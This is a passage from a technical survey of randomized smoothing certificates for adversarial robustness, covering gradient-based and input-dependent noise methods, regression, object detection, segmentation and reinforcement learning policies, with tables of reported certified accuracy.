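| p_A alone | 0.25 | 0.67 | 1.28 | 2.33 |
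| p_A and a slope of zero | 0.68 | 1.12 | 1.64 | 2.58 |

The gain is large only for close votes. A slope of zero shows that f's errors are balanced around x, but two error regions on opposite sides of x can produce that balance. The attacker needs to reach only one of them, so the radius is roughly what the standard formula gives for half the error rate. Levine and colleagues prove that no certificate can guarantee a larger radius from the error rate and the slope alone, and they call this a negative result.

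Measuring the slope also requires many samples, because a gradient estimated from votes is very noisy in high dimension. Mohapatra and colleagues estimate that computing it directly would take 10 billion samples for a CIFAR-10 image and nearly a trillion for an ImageNet image. The ℓ2 certificate needs only the gradient's length, which both groups estimate from dot products between independent samples. The number of samples then grows with d in one method and with √d in the other. On MNIST images shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels, Levine and colleagues saw no significant gains with fewer than 10 million samples. Mohapatra and colleagues used 200,000 samples on CIFAR-10 and 1.25 million on ImageNet, and their ℓ2 gains were marginal.

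They gained much more against ℓ1 attacks and attacks confined to the red channel, where the gradient's direction matters. Suppose the slope is at its maximum, so f must be a half-space, and the gradient is spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. Changing a single value then moves the image towards the boundary by only 1/55 of the change, so the certified ℓ1 radius is 55 times the ℓ2 radius. With p_A alone, the two radii are equal. Uniform noise still gives larger ℓ1 radii but does poorly in ℓ2, so the gradient certificate is most useful when the attacker may choose either norm.

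Mohapatra and colleagues prove that the derivatives of all orders at x determine a Gaussian-smoothed classifier everywhere. A certificate that used them all would be exact, except that it would treat all the other classes as one, so the impossibility theorems do not apply to it. But the derivatives would have to be estimated from the classifier's votes on noisy samples, and a CIFAR-10 image has 4.7 million distinct second derivatives alone.

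### Noise in opposite pairs

Levine and colleagues also propose a measurement called dipole smoothing, which needs less computation. For every noise vector ε, it runs f on both x + ε and x − ε. If f is wrong on both copies, the two errors lie in opposite directions from x, so no single perturbation moves the image towards both.

When p_A is 0.9, the certificate gives the standard radius, 1.28σ, if the errors never come in opposite pairs. If they always do, it gives 1.64σ, the same as for a slope of zero. If errors are independent within each pair, both copies are wrong 1% of the time and the radius is 1.31σ, 2% larger than the standard radius. At p_A = 0.6, independence raises the radius from 0.25σ to 0.31σ.

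The number of samples does not depend on d. However, a given number of network runs yields half as many independent draws, and the failure probability has to cover two estimates. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Levine and colleagues found modest gains, mainly with a million samples and for images whose radius was already small. For some images with large radii, the radius shrank, typically by less than 1%.

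### A second noise distribution

*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* also collects votes under a second kind of noise. The smoothed classifier stays the same, and the second set of votes only narrows down what f could be. The certificate must then hold for the worst classifier that matches both vote shares. Finding that classifier is an optimization problem with two unknown multipliers, which a binary search can solve quickly. A further search finds the largest safe radius. The method accounts for sampling error in both vote shares and rounding error in the numerical integrals, so the result is sound.

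The paper's main theorem promises an ℓ2 radius that grows with √d, which would keep the ℓ∞ radius constant as images get larger. It depends on two conditions:

- The base classifier must be right on essentially *all* noisy copies whose noise vector is shorter than some length T. The paper calls this concentration. T is a chosen percentile of the length of Gaussian noise, and in high dimension any ordinary percentile is close to σ√d.
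- The smoothing noise must vary widely in length. Gaussian noise does not, since nearly all of it has a length within about 2σ of σ√d. The paper therefore uses a generalized Gaussian, whose density has an extra factor of ‖ε‖^(−2k), with k just below d/2.

An example with the paper's ImageNet setting, k = d/2 − 4, shows how the conditions work together. Suppose f is right inside a ball of radius σ√d around the original input and wrong outside it. With the generalized noise, about 57% of noisy copies fall inside the ball. A perturbation δ is nearly at right angles to the noise, so it adds about ‖δ‖² to a copy's squared distance from the original input. Half of the copies are still inside the ball when ‖δ‖ reaches 0.29σ√d. With Gaussian noise, a far shorter perturbation would push nearly all of them out.

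The theorem itself guarantees a smaller radius, 0.02σ√d, for sufficiently large d. For an ImageNet image this is 7.8σ. The corresponding ℓ∞ radius is 0.02σ regardless of d, or 2.6/255 at σ = 0.5.

The concentration condition is very strong. At σ = 0.5, the ball around an ImageNet photograph has a radius of about 194. Two photographs whose pixel values all differ by 0.4 are 155 apart, so the ball contains many pictures of other things. If f correctly classifies one of them, along with images extremely close to it, the condition fails. The paper reports that a well-trained ImageNet network may meet the condition for a significant share of inputs, but such a test relies on random samples, which would almost never land in so small a region.

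Finite sampling also limits the certified radius. After 100,000 unanimous votes, f could still be wrong on 7 in 100,000 noisy copies, which is why the Gaussian radius is capped at 3.8σ. The generalized noise raises this cap, but the cap doesn't grow with d, so the radius can't keep growing with √d when the number of samples is fixed. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* also finds in simulations that sampling error quickly suppresses this growth, although the radius continues to rise as the number of samples increases from 200,000 to 800,000.

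A modest but consistent improvement remains. *[Re] Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2023) repeated the experiments. The table gives certified accuracy (%) at σ = 0.5.

| Training | Certificate | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation | Standard | 53.7 | 41.3 | 27.7 | 17.1 | 9.1 | 2.8 |
| Noise augmentation | Double sampling, original | 54.1 | 42.7 | 30.6 | 20.3 | 12.6 | 4.0 |
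| Noise augmentation | Double sampling, repeated | 52.8 | 40.6 | 29.6 | 20.2 | 12.0 | 4.7 |
| Consistency | Standard | 49.2 | 43.9 | 38.0 | 32.3 | 23.8 | 18.1 |
| Consistency | Double sampling, original | 49.6 | 44.1 | 38.7 | 35.2 | 28.1 | 19.7 |
| Consistency | Double sampling, repeated | 50.3 | 44.8 | 39.8 | 34.2 | 27.7 | 21.1 |

Double sampling adds up to about four points at medium radii and almost none at small ones. By comparison, switching from noise augmentation to consistency training adds 15 points at radius 1.0. Double sampling can be combined with better training, though, and it requires only a second set of votes and an extra calculation whose running time hardly depends on the network.

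### A known Lipschitz constant

The worst-case classifier's output jumps from one class to another at the boundary of a half-space. If the base network's scores have a known Lipschitz constant L, they can't jump, so the worst case becomes a ramp that falls from 1 to 0 over a distance of 1/L.

For example, suppose σ is 0.5 and the correct class has an average score of 0.9 under noise. The standard radius is 0.64. If L is 1, the ramp is 1 unit wide and the radius rises to 0.74. If L is 10, the ramp is much steeper and the radius increases by less than 1%. A Lipschitz constant therefore helps only if it is not much larger than 1/σ, and the known bounds for ordinary trained networks are far larger than that. The user would have to train a network with a small constant, and so could no longer use just any base classifier. The argument also applies only to averaged scores, because hard votes are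 discontinuous.

In *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) combine Lipschitz continuity with less conservative confidence intervals. They report higher certified accuracy and a smaller gap between the robustness that smoothing can prove and the robustness measured with attacks. A Lipschitz bound needs no extra votes, so most of the extra computation happens during training.

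### Why σ can't simply be chosen for each input

The other approach keeps the formula and changes the noise. Some images are still recognizable at σ = 1.0, while others need σ = 0.25, so using one noise level for all of them makes some certified radii smaller than they need to be. But trying several levels on each input and keeping the one with the largest certified radius breaks the proof, because the altered input goes through the same selection and may get a different σ.

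Suppose inputs lie on a line, and f classifies those between −1 and 1 as "cat" and all others as "dog". The system may use σ = 0.5 or σ = 2, whichever gives the larger certified radius.

| Input | With σ = 0.5 | With σ = 2 | System's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cat, 95% of votes, radius 0.85 | dog, 62%, radius 0.60 | cat |
| 0.5 | cat, 84%, radius 0.50 | dog, 63%, radius 0.65 | dog |

At 0, the system returns "cat" and reports a radius of 0.85, but at 0.5, well inside that radius, it returns "dog". Cohen and colleagues' theorem still holds because its guarantee here is for the classifier with σ fixed at 0.5, which returns "cat" at both points, and not for the system.

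Sun and colleagues describe a fix that Wang and colleagues (2021) and Alfarra and colleagues (2022) adopted. The system stores a ball around each input it has processed, along with the σ it used there. Any later input inside the ball gets the same σ, so the noise level is constant wherever the certificate applies.

This makes the certificate valid, but the answers depend on the order of the inputs. In the example, if 0 arrives first, its ball covers 0.5 and both inputs get "cat". If 0.5 arrives first, its ball of radius 0.65 covers 0 and both get "dog". An attacker could exploit this by sending inputs early. The system also has to process inputs one after another, so it can't split them among independent machines.

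### How slowly σ may change

In *Intriguing Properties of Input-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) studied rules that vary σ only gradually from point to point. According to Sun and colleagues' summary of the result, a proof based on the Neyman–Pearson lemma can't let σ vary freely enough to be useful.

The length of high-dimensional noise reveals σ very precisely. For a CIFAR-10 image, Gaussian noise has a typical length of 55σ, with a standard deviation of only 0.7σ. A worst-case classifier can therefore ignore direction and answer c_A whenever the noise is shorter than a threshold. If p_A is 0.99, the threshold lies about 1.6σ above the typical length, so raising σ by 3% puts half of the noise beyond it, even without counting the effect of the shift in position.

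In general, the tolerable relative increase in σ is about Φ⁻¹(p_A)/√(2d), which is 0.4% for an ImageNet image with the same p_A. Useful adaptation requires much larger changes, such as doubling σ from 0.25 to 0.5, so a continuous rule would have to spread the change over a distance many times the certified radius.

### Adapting in several steps

One sound design lets the system adapt only to earlier noisy observations of the input. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu et al., 2024) does this in two stages that share a fixed noise budget. It tracks the budget with composition rules from differential privacy, which bound how much several noisy answers about the same data can reveal together.

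Suppose the first stage sees the image with noise σ₁ and the second sees it with fresh noise σ₂. An attack shifts both noisy images, and the best test for the attack would combine them. For Gaussian noise, the two together are exactly as informative as a single noisy image with noise σ, where

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂².

The second stage may depend on the first stage's output in any way, because the analysis already accounts for that output. The usual radius then applies with this combined σ. For example, two stages with σ = 0.71 each give the same guarantee as one stage with σ = 0.5, so adapting requires about 40% more noise in each stage.

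The system can make up for that loss against ℓ∞ attacks. If the first stage finds that only a quarter of the pixels matter, the second can discard the rest. A change of up to e per value then has an ℓ2 length of at most e√(d/4) in the second stage, half the earlier maximum, so half as much noise gives the same protection. An ℓ2 attacker can put the whole perturbation into the remaining pixels, so discarding the others doesn't reduce the noise needed. This fits Sun and colleagues' criticism that the framework doesn't carry over to ℓ2 attacks. They also object that it can only divide a fixed budget and can't give one image more noise in total than another.

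### Certifying the choice of noise

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* lets the total vary. (It is unrelated to the similarly named 2024 method for high-dimensional inputs.) Sun and colleagues treat the choice of σ as a classification problem in its own right and smooth that too:

1. A network called the variance estimator votes on noisy copies of the input, and the winning option becomes the noise level, for example 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0. CERTIFY gives a radius R_σ within which this choice can't change.
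2. The main classifier votes on new noisy copies at the chosen level. CERTIFY gives a radius R_c for the class.
3. The final radius is the smaller of R_σ and R_c.

Each certification is allowed a failure probability of α/2, which keeps the total within α. This barely reduces the radius, which drops from 0.828 to 0.827 with 100,000 samples, σ = 1.0 and an estimated probability of 0.8.

The proof relies on the system using the same σ everywhere inside R_σ. There it coincides with an ordinary smoothed classifier, so the standard theorem applies. Outside R_σ, the noise may jump by any amount. In the cat and dog example, σ switches at about 0.37, so the certificate at 0 could extend no further than that. Sun and colleagues say they avoid the limits that Súkeník and colleagues found by using the proof by slopes instead of the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Either proof would work, because the limits don't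 apply when σ is constant inside the certified ball.

The difficulty is training an estimator that is both accurate and stable. Sun and colleagues label each training image by certifying it at every noise level, with only 100 samples per level. They then train the estimator on soft labels, which penalize a bad choice in proportion to the certified radius it loses. For example, an image with radii of 0, 1.6 and 0 at the three levels can be certified only at the middle level, while an image with radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 loses little at any level. They also apply the consistency penalty to the estimator, so that R_σ limits fewer certificates. Finally, they fine-tune the main classifier at the noise levels that the estimator chooses.

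The table gives their CIFAR-10 results with diffusion denoising and 10,000 samples, in percent. The fixed noise levels use a classifier without fine-tuning.

| Method | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 35.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 38.2 | 19.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 25.2 | 14.5 | 7.3 | 4.9 |
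| Multi-scale | 76.5 | 39.2 | 28.5 | 16.0 | 7.9 | 5.3 |
| Dual, no fine-tuning | 68.3 | 41.3 | 29.0 | 12.7 | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| Dual, fine-tuned | 70.5 | 45.3 | 34.2 | 17.8 | 8.8 | 6.7 |

The headline gains of 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% at radii 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 are relative to the multi-scale method's results. That method is the earlier scheme that picks the highest workable noise level. The first two correspond to absolute gains of 6.1 and 5.7 percentage points.

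The classifier with fixed noise of σ = 0.5 beats the fine-tuned dual system at every radius in the table up to 1.25, even without being fine-tuned itself. But the dual system still certifies some images at radii where σ = 0.5 certifies none. It also beats fixed σ = 1.0 at those radii, but only with fine-tuning.

ImageNet shows much the same trade, with two noise levels to choose from.

| Method | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
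|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Multi-scale | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Dual, fine-tuned | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

The reported gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 are again relative improvements over the multi-scale method, equal to 4.8, 7.0 and 2.8 percentage points. At every radius in the table, one of the two fixed levels does better than the dual system. A user who chose σ = 0.5 would gain up to 4.4 points at radii up to 1.5 but lose the 17% at radius 2.0.

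An estimator that always chose σ well, with a large enough R_σ, would match or beat every fixed level. The shortfall therefore comes from poor choices of σ and from certificates limited by R_σ. Having more levels to choose from makes both problems worse. On CIFAR-10, adding σ = 0.75 to the three levels lowered certified accuracy at every radius. Restricting the choice to 0.25 and 0.5 worked better. Without fine-tuning, the two-level system classified 78% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 73% for fixed σ = 0.5. At radius 0.5, it certified 48% of images, compared with 49% for the fixed level.

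Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 22.6 seconds on an RTX 4090 graphics card, 60% longer than standard smoothing with the same denoiser. Preparation takes a lot of computation on large datasets, because creating the training labels requires certifying the training images at every noise level. For ImageNet, this took about 42 hours on 128 graphics cards, while the whole CIFAR-10 pipeline took about 20 hours on one card.

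The estimator can also choose between networks, since the proof allows the main classifier to differ across σ. Sun and colleagues paired a fine-tuned denoising model for σ = 0.25 with the network trained on easy images for σ = 1.0. This pair gave a better trade-off between small and large radii than a pair of off-the-shelf models. On the inputs assigned to each network, the system can do no better than that network alone.

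## Can smoothing certify regression, segmentation and object detection?

The certificates so far guarantee that a predicted class stays the same, but an age estimator returns a number, an object detector returns a list of boxes, and a segmentation network labels every pixel. For a number, the natural guarantee is a range that the output can't leave under any perturbation shorter than r. Guarantees for boxes and labelled images combine smaller guarantees, one for each coordinate or pixel.

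### Why the mean gives weak bounds

The simplest way to smooth a regression model is to average its outputs over noisy copies of the input, as *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) does. If the outputs have known limits, the proof by slopes applies once they are rescaled to between 0 and 1.

The resulting bound is loose. Suppose a model predicts the horizontal position of an object's edge in an image 640 pixels wide, and its mean output is 320. For a perturbation of length σ/2, the proof guarantees only that the mean stays between about 197 and 443. This range depends only on the mean and the output limits of 0 and 640, so it is just as wide when all the noisy outputs lie within a pixel of each other.

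The mean has no guarantee if the model's outputs are unbounded. If f returns a huge number on 1% of noisy copies, a perturbation of length σ/2 can raise that share to 3.4%, which shifts the mean by an amount that grows with the number. *RS-Reg* (Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2024) therefore certifies averaging only for models with bounded outputs.

### Median smoothing

*Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Curry et al., 2020) uses the median of the noisy outputs instead of the mean. Each output either falls below a threshold y or doesn't, so the usual bound for a two-class vote applies. A perturbation of length r can lower the probability of falling below y by at most r/σ standard deviations on the normal curve.

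Suppose an attack can move x by at most r = σ/2. Φ(0.5) is about 0.69, so let y be the 69th percentile of the outputs on noisy copies of x. After the attack, at least 50% of outputs still fall below y, so the new median can't exceed y. By the same argument, it can't fall below the old 31st percentile. In general, the new median lies between the old percentiles Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ), which are the 16th and 84th for r = σ.

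The width of this range depends on how much the outputs vary. If the predicted edge positions are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 pixels, a perturbation of length σ/2 can move the median by at most 2 pixels, compared with about 120 for the mean in the earlier example. A few absurd outputs don't affect the range unless they reach the percentiles that set it.

In practice, the certifier sorts the sampled outputs and picks positions slightly further out than the target percentiles. The binomial distribution determines how much further, much as it does for the Clopper–Pearson bound. With 2,000 samples, r = 1.44σ and 99.999% confidence, the upper limit is roughly the 1,900th value instead of the 1,850th. The certificate limits how far the median can move but doesn't bound its original error.

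The method works whatever the number represents, so it is easy to apply to other tasks. *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (2024), for example, uses it to certify watermarks.

### Trimmed averages

Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues (2024) compromise between the mean and the median in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models*. They discard a share α of the outputs at each end and average the rest. (This α is unrelated to the failure probability.) The result is the mean when α = 0 and the median when α is near one half.

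The user first sets an accepted range for the output. A system that locates a camera in a scene 100 metres across might accept errors of up to 0.5 metres. Suppose each of 50 noisy outputs has a 90% chance of falling within the range. One extreme enough output can move an untrimmed average outside the range, so the average is guaranteed to be within it only if all 50 outputs are, which happens 0.5% of the time. Discarding the ten highest and ten lowest outputs before averaging guarantees an average within the range if no more than ten outputs fall outside it, which happens 99% of the time.

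The certified radius is

σ × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)),

where p is the probability that one noisy output at x falls within the range, and q is the lowest value of that probability at which the trimmed average still does so with a chance P, which the user chooses. With p = 0.95 and P = 0.9, a single noisy output has a radius of 0.36σ. Averaging 50 outputs with 20% trimmed from each end lowers q from 0.9 to about 0.855, which raises the radius to 0.59σ.

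The guarantee holds with probability P on each run of the smoothed model, even if p is known exactly. With P = 0.9, an attack inside the certified radius may succeed on one run in ten, and an attacker who can resubmit the same input can repeat it until it succeeds. Using more samples allows a P closer to 1.

*Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) tested the defence, but not its certificates, on an idealized model of network training. Trimming kept the error under attack stable on one-dimensional data but performed poorly on high-dimensional and real data.

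### Adding the variance and the slope

In *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, Zhang and Frank (2026) object that α-smoothing defines its accepted range around the base model's output, although the user receives the smoothed output. Their certificate bounds how far the smoothed prediction can move from its value on the clean input.

They return to the mean but also measure the variance C of the noisy outputs. Rare extreme outputs inflate the variance, so knowing it is small rules out the case that made the mean uncertifiable. A perturbation of length r can then move the mean by at most

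√C × √(exp(r²/σ²) − 1).

For r = σ/2, this is 0.53 times the standard deviation of the outputs. If the certifier also measures G, the length of the smoothed model's gradient, the limit becomes

rG + √(C − σ²G²) × √(exp(r²/σ²) − 1 − r²/σ²).

At a slope of zero, this limit is only 0.18 standard deviations for the same r. For bounded outputs, they recommend a version with a numerical search that accounts for the mean and the output limits as well. The table gives the average certified ℓ2 radius over 100 images for each task, with the best noise level for each method.

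| Task | Accepted change | α-smoothing | Mean and variance | Mean, variance and slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation of a handwritten digit | 10° | 0.120 | 0.090 | 0.210 |
| Age from a photograph | 6 years | 0.817 | 1.651 | 2.152 |

The slope helps on both tasks, and α-smoothing certified no positive radius for 59 of the 100 faces. But the comparison is imperfect, because the probability of 0.9 is defined differently in the two methods. For α-smoothing it is the chance that a run stays within the range, while for the new method it is the confidence in the measurements. The main experiments also leave out Chiang and colleagues' percentile bound.

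A more serious weakness is that the confidence intervals for C and G assume a sample large enough for the estimates to be normally distributed, so, as Zhang and Frank acknowledge, they are not strictly guaranteed to be valid for any finite sample. When they attacked 100 certified digit predictions, two moved by more than 10° inside the certified radius, one of them at only 39% of that radius. They attribute this to estimation error, and two failures in 100 is within the 5% that their intervals allowed in that test. Median smoothing uses exact binomial bounds, which are valid for finite samples.

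### Object detection

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with four coordinates and a label. Chiang and colleagues treat the whole detector as f and apply median smoothing to every number in the list, including the label. They certify a label only if its upper and lower bounds are equal.

The difficulty is that the list changes length and order from one noisy copy to the next. If a dog appears in only some copies, every later entry moves down by one place, and the median may compare a car's coordinates with a bicycle's. Chiang and colleagues reduce this problem in two ways:

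- They sort the boxes by location, so that the same object tends to get the same place in the list.
- They divide the boxes into bins by label and by position in a 3 by 3 grid. An unreliable dog then can't disturb the entries for cars.

Empty places in the list of detected boxes are filled with infinity. If the upper bound for a box's coordinates is infinite, an attack might remove the box, so the box gets no certificate.

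A box counts as certifiably correct if even the worst box within its bounds has an intersection over union above 0.5 with the true box. Intersection over union is the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. With bounds of 10 pixels on each edge, a correctly placed box of 100 by 100 pixels is certifiably correct, because the worst box is 80 by 80 and scores 0.64. With bounds of 15 pixels, the worst box is 70 by 70 and scores 0.49, which is too low.

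Chiang and colleagues tested YOLOv3, a standard detector, on 5,000 images of everyday scenes with σ = 0.25. Their main measure was average precision, which combines the share of returned boxes that are correct (precision) with the share of true objects found (recall). Average precision fell from 48.7% for the original detector to 32.0% after smoothing, and the value certified for perturbations of length up to 0.36 was 4.2%. Without a denoiser in front of the detector, the certified value was 0.4%. Two detectors that scored higher than YOLOv3 before smoothing had certified values below 2%.

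The next table shows how the guarantee weakens with the length of the attack. It covers 500 images and counts only the detector's high-confidence boxes, so recall is low even without an attack.

| Attack length | No attack | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision (%) | 89.3 | 63.1 | 41.4 | 28.9 | 15.8 |
| Recall (%) | 16.1 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 9.1 | 6.8 |

Certified precision falls faster because it divides the number of correct boxes by the largest number of boxes an attack might produce. That largest number grows quickly with the attack length.

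An actual attack lowered recall by only 1.1%, so Chiang and colleagues conclude that their bound is probably quite loose. One likely reason is that the certificate bounds each coordinate separately and then combines the worst values, even though there may be no single perturbation that produces them all. However, the attack estimated its gradients from only five noisy samples, so a stronger attack might have lowered recall further.

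The certificate covers the position, size and label of each certified box, and the total number of boxes. It gives no guarantee for objects that the smoothed detector misses on the clean image, or against stickers and printed patches, whose ℓ2 length is usually far above 0.36. Chiang and colleagues concede that the results are far below what real applications require.

### Segmentation

A segmentation network assigns a class, such as "road" or "person", to every pixel. Treating the whole labelled image as one class fails, because changing one pixel's label makes a different class, so no labelling gets a majority. Certifying each pixel and taking the smallest radius also fails, because nearly every image has some ambiguous pixels.

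Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, let the system abstain on those pixels. Their algorithm, SegCertify, fixes a threshold τ, such as 0.75, and certifies the pixels whose top class has a probability above it. These pixels all get the same radius, σΦ⁻¹(τ), and the guarantee holds for all of them at once under one perturbation of the whole image. The procedure is as follows:

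1. As in CERTIFY, guess the top class at each pixel from a few noisy copies, and count the votes for it on n fresh ones.
2. For each pixel, compute the chance of at least that many votes if the true probability were only τ. This is the pixel's p-value.
3. Return the class where the p-value is small enough, and abstain elsewhere.

The allowed chance of error in each test has to account for the number of tests. Each image in Cityscapes, a standard dataset of street scenes, has about 2.1 million pixels. If each pixel's test had a 0.1% chance of a false certificate, an image could have up to 2,100 false certificates on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed 0.1% by the number of pixels, which limits the chance of even one false certificate in the image to 0.1%. With n = 100 and τ = 0.75, a pixel then needs 98 votes instead of the 89 that a single test would need.

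SegCertify normally uses the Holm correction, which is less strict and gives the same guarantee. It sorts the p-values of the N pixels and compares the smallest with α/N, the next with α/(N − 1), and so on until one fails. After 90% of the pixels have passed, the limit is ten times α/N, and 97 votes are enough.

The table gives results for 100 Cityscapes images. "Scale" is the size to which the network shrinks each noisy image before labelling it. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) measures the overlap between the predicted and true regions of each class, averaged equally over classes.

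| Scale | σ | Radius | Correct and certified pixels (%) | mIoU | Abstentions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.25 | 0.17 | 88 | 0.59 | 11 |
| Full | 0.5 | 0.34 | 34 | 0.06 | 40 |
| Half | 0.25 | 0.17 | 88 | 0.54 | 6 |
| Half | 0.5 | 0.34 | 86 | 0.54 | 10 |
| Quarter | 0.5 | 0.82 | 77 | 0.38 | 20 |

An ordinary network at full scale labels 97% of pixels correctly, with an mIoU of 0.81. The larger drop in mIoU suggests that the certified pixels are mostly from common classes with large regions. Shrinking the image averages out much of the noise, as in Cohen and colleagues' resolution argument, and at σ = 0.5 the method works only if the image is shrunk. On Pascal Context, a harder dataset with 59 classes, SegCertify certifies 55% of pixels correctly at radius 0.17, while an ordinary network labels 77% correctly.

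These radii are small for such large images. A radius of 0.17 covers a one-step change to about 1,850 of an image's 6.3 million colour values. Each full-scale image took 93 seconds. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) report that Lipschitz networks are about 600 times faster.

Fischer and colleagues prove that the output at a certified pixel can't change to another class within the radius. Their proof doesn't rule out an abstention, although they state that the output can't change. As with PREDICT, an attack nearly as long as the radius may force an abstention, here by lowering the top class's probability below τ. The guarantee is still useful in deployment, because any class SegCertify returns for a pixel of an attacked image is also the most probable one at that pixel in the clean original, provided the original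 lies within the radius. The attacker can make SegCertify abstain at some pixels but can't make it return a false label. SegCertify guarantees nothing at pixels where it abstains.

SegCertify also assumes that the attacker can direct the whole perturbation against every pixel at once. LocalizedLP, by Schuchardt and colleagues, gives a better collective guarantee by using the fact that each label depends mostly on nearby pixels. According to Massena and colleagues, it takes about 15 times as many samples, and Schuchardt and colleagues report a runtime of 1,204 seconds per image. Another follow-up, *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (2023), combines certified segmentation with diffusion models.

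### Coarser labels instead of abstentions

Many abstentions occur because related classes, such as "car" and "truck", split the votes. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) introduces AdaptiveCertify, which certifies such a pixel as "vehicle" instead. The algorithm uses the first batch of noisy copies to measure the gap between the average scores of the top two classes at each pixel. The smaller the gap, the coarser the label it tests on the second batch. The batches are separate for the same reason as in CERTIFY.

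Coarse labels are easier to certify but less informative, and a label covering every class is trivial to certify. Anani and colleagues therefore score each correct certified label by how much it narrows down the classes. With 19 classes, an exact label scores 1 and a group of four classes scores 1 − log 4/log 19, or 0.53. The table compares the two algorithms on 100 images from each of four datasets.

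| Dataset | Abstentions, SegCertify (%) | Abstentions, AdaptiveCertify (%) | Score, SegCertify | Score, AdaptiveCertify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 7.3 | 5.2 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| ACDC (driving in bad conditions) | 21.8 | 16.4 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Pascal Context | 20.6 | 16.1 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| COCO-Stuff (171 classes) | 21.7 | 14.2 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

Abstentions fall by a fifth to a third, but the score rises by only 0.01 or 0.02, even though Anani and colleagues tuned the gap thresholds to maximize it. The benefit depends on the use. For planning a car's path, it may be enough to identify something as an obstacle, in which case a certified "vehicle" label is nearly as good as "truck" and much better than an abstention.

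An attack within the radius may still change how coarse the returned label is, because AdaptiveCertify chooses the level separately for each image, but the attack can't produce a contradictory label. For example, it may change "vehicle" to "truck" but not to "person". Both the old and the new label must have a probability above one half on the attacked image, so they overlap, and in this hierarchy, if two labels overlap, one contains the other.

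## Can smoothing certify reinforcement learning policies and language models?

A reinforcement learning agent makes a long series of decisions, each of which affects what it observes next. Its policy maps each observation, such as a video game frame, to an action. The total reward over an episode, one complete run of the task, measures its success. An attacker alters the observations to lower that total.

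Certifying each action separately gives only a weak guarantee for the total reward. The guarantee covers only attacks smaller than the smallest certified radius in the episode, even if that radius belongs to an action that hardly matters, such as a move in Pong while the ball is flying away from the agent's paddle. Once an attack changes one action, the agent enters states for which nobody has computed a certificate. The attacker can observe this, adapt the next perturbation, and concentrate most of the attack on decisive moments.

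### One budget for the whole episode

*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) certifies the total reward directly. The agent adds fresh Gaussian noise to each observation and acts on that one noisy copy, rather than taking a vote over many copies. The attacker may choose each perturbation after seeing everything that has happened so far, but all the perturbations in the episode, joined into one vector, must have an ℓ2 norm of at most B.

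Cohen and colleagues' theorem would apply to this long vector if the attacker had to fix every perturbation in advance. But the agent's actions can reveal something about the noise it drew, and the attacker can use this to choose the next perturbation. The noisy observations then no longer follow the shifted Gaussian distribution that the proof requires.

Kumar and colleagues therefore prove an adaptive version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which works backwards from the end of the episode:

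1. Random choices don't help the attacker, so each perturbation can be a fixed function of what has happened so far. The attacker may also spend the whole budget.
2. At the last step, only the length of the perturbation affects the worst case, so the attacker can always use the same direction. The length is whatever remains of the budget, which is already settled before the agent draws its noise at the second-to-last step.
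3. The last two perturbations therefore act as one fixed shift. A single perturbation of the same total length at the second-to-last step does equal damage in the worst case.
4. Repeating this argument moves the whole budget to the first step, which leaves the ordinary Gaussian problem.

If an outcome has probability p without an attack, it therefore keeps a probability of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

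This is the same bound as for an attacker who can't adapt. For example, an agent that wins 95% of its games still wins at least 74% when B = σ and 36% when B = 2σ. The bound is tight because a one-step game with a half-space policy attains it. For games with scores, Kumar and colleagues bound the probability of reaching each possible score and combine these into a bound on the average score.

Kumar and colleagues tested smoothed agents on four tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, driving an underpowered car up a hill, and playing the Atari games Pong and Freeway. Each certificate used 10,000 episodes and had 95% confidence. Computing one for a single round of Pong takes a little over an hour. In Pong and the pole task, the certified average reward was higher than the reward an undefended agent earned under attack. Attacks on the smoothed agents did much less damage than the certificates allow,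 but they can't tell whether the certificates are loose or the attacks are weak.

The method failed on a full game of Pong, in which a player needs 21 goals to win. The bound must hold even for a game in which one early perturbation ruins every later round, but rounds of Pong are almost independent. An attacker would need √21, or about 4.6, times the budget for one round to disturb 21 rounds equally, and the certificate does not account for this.

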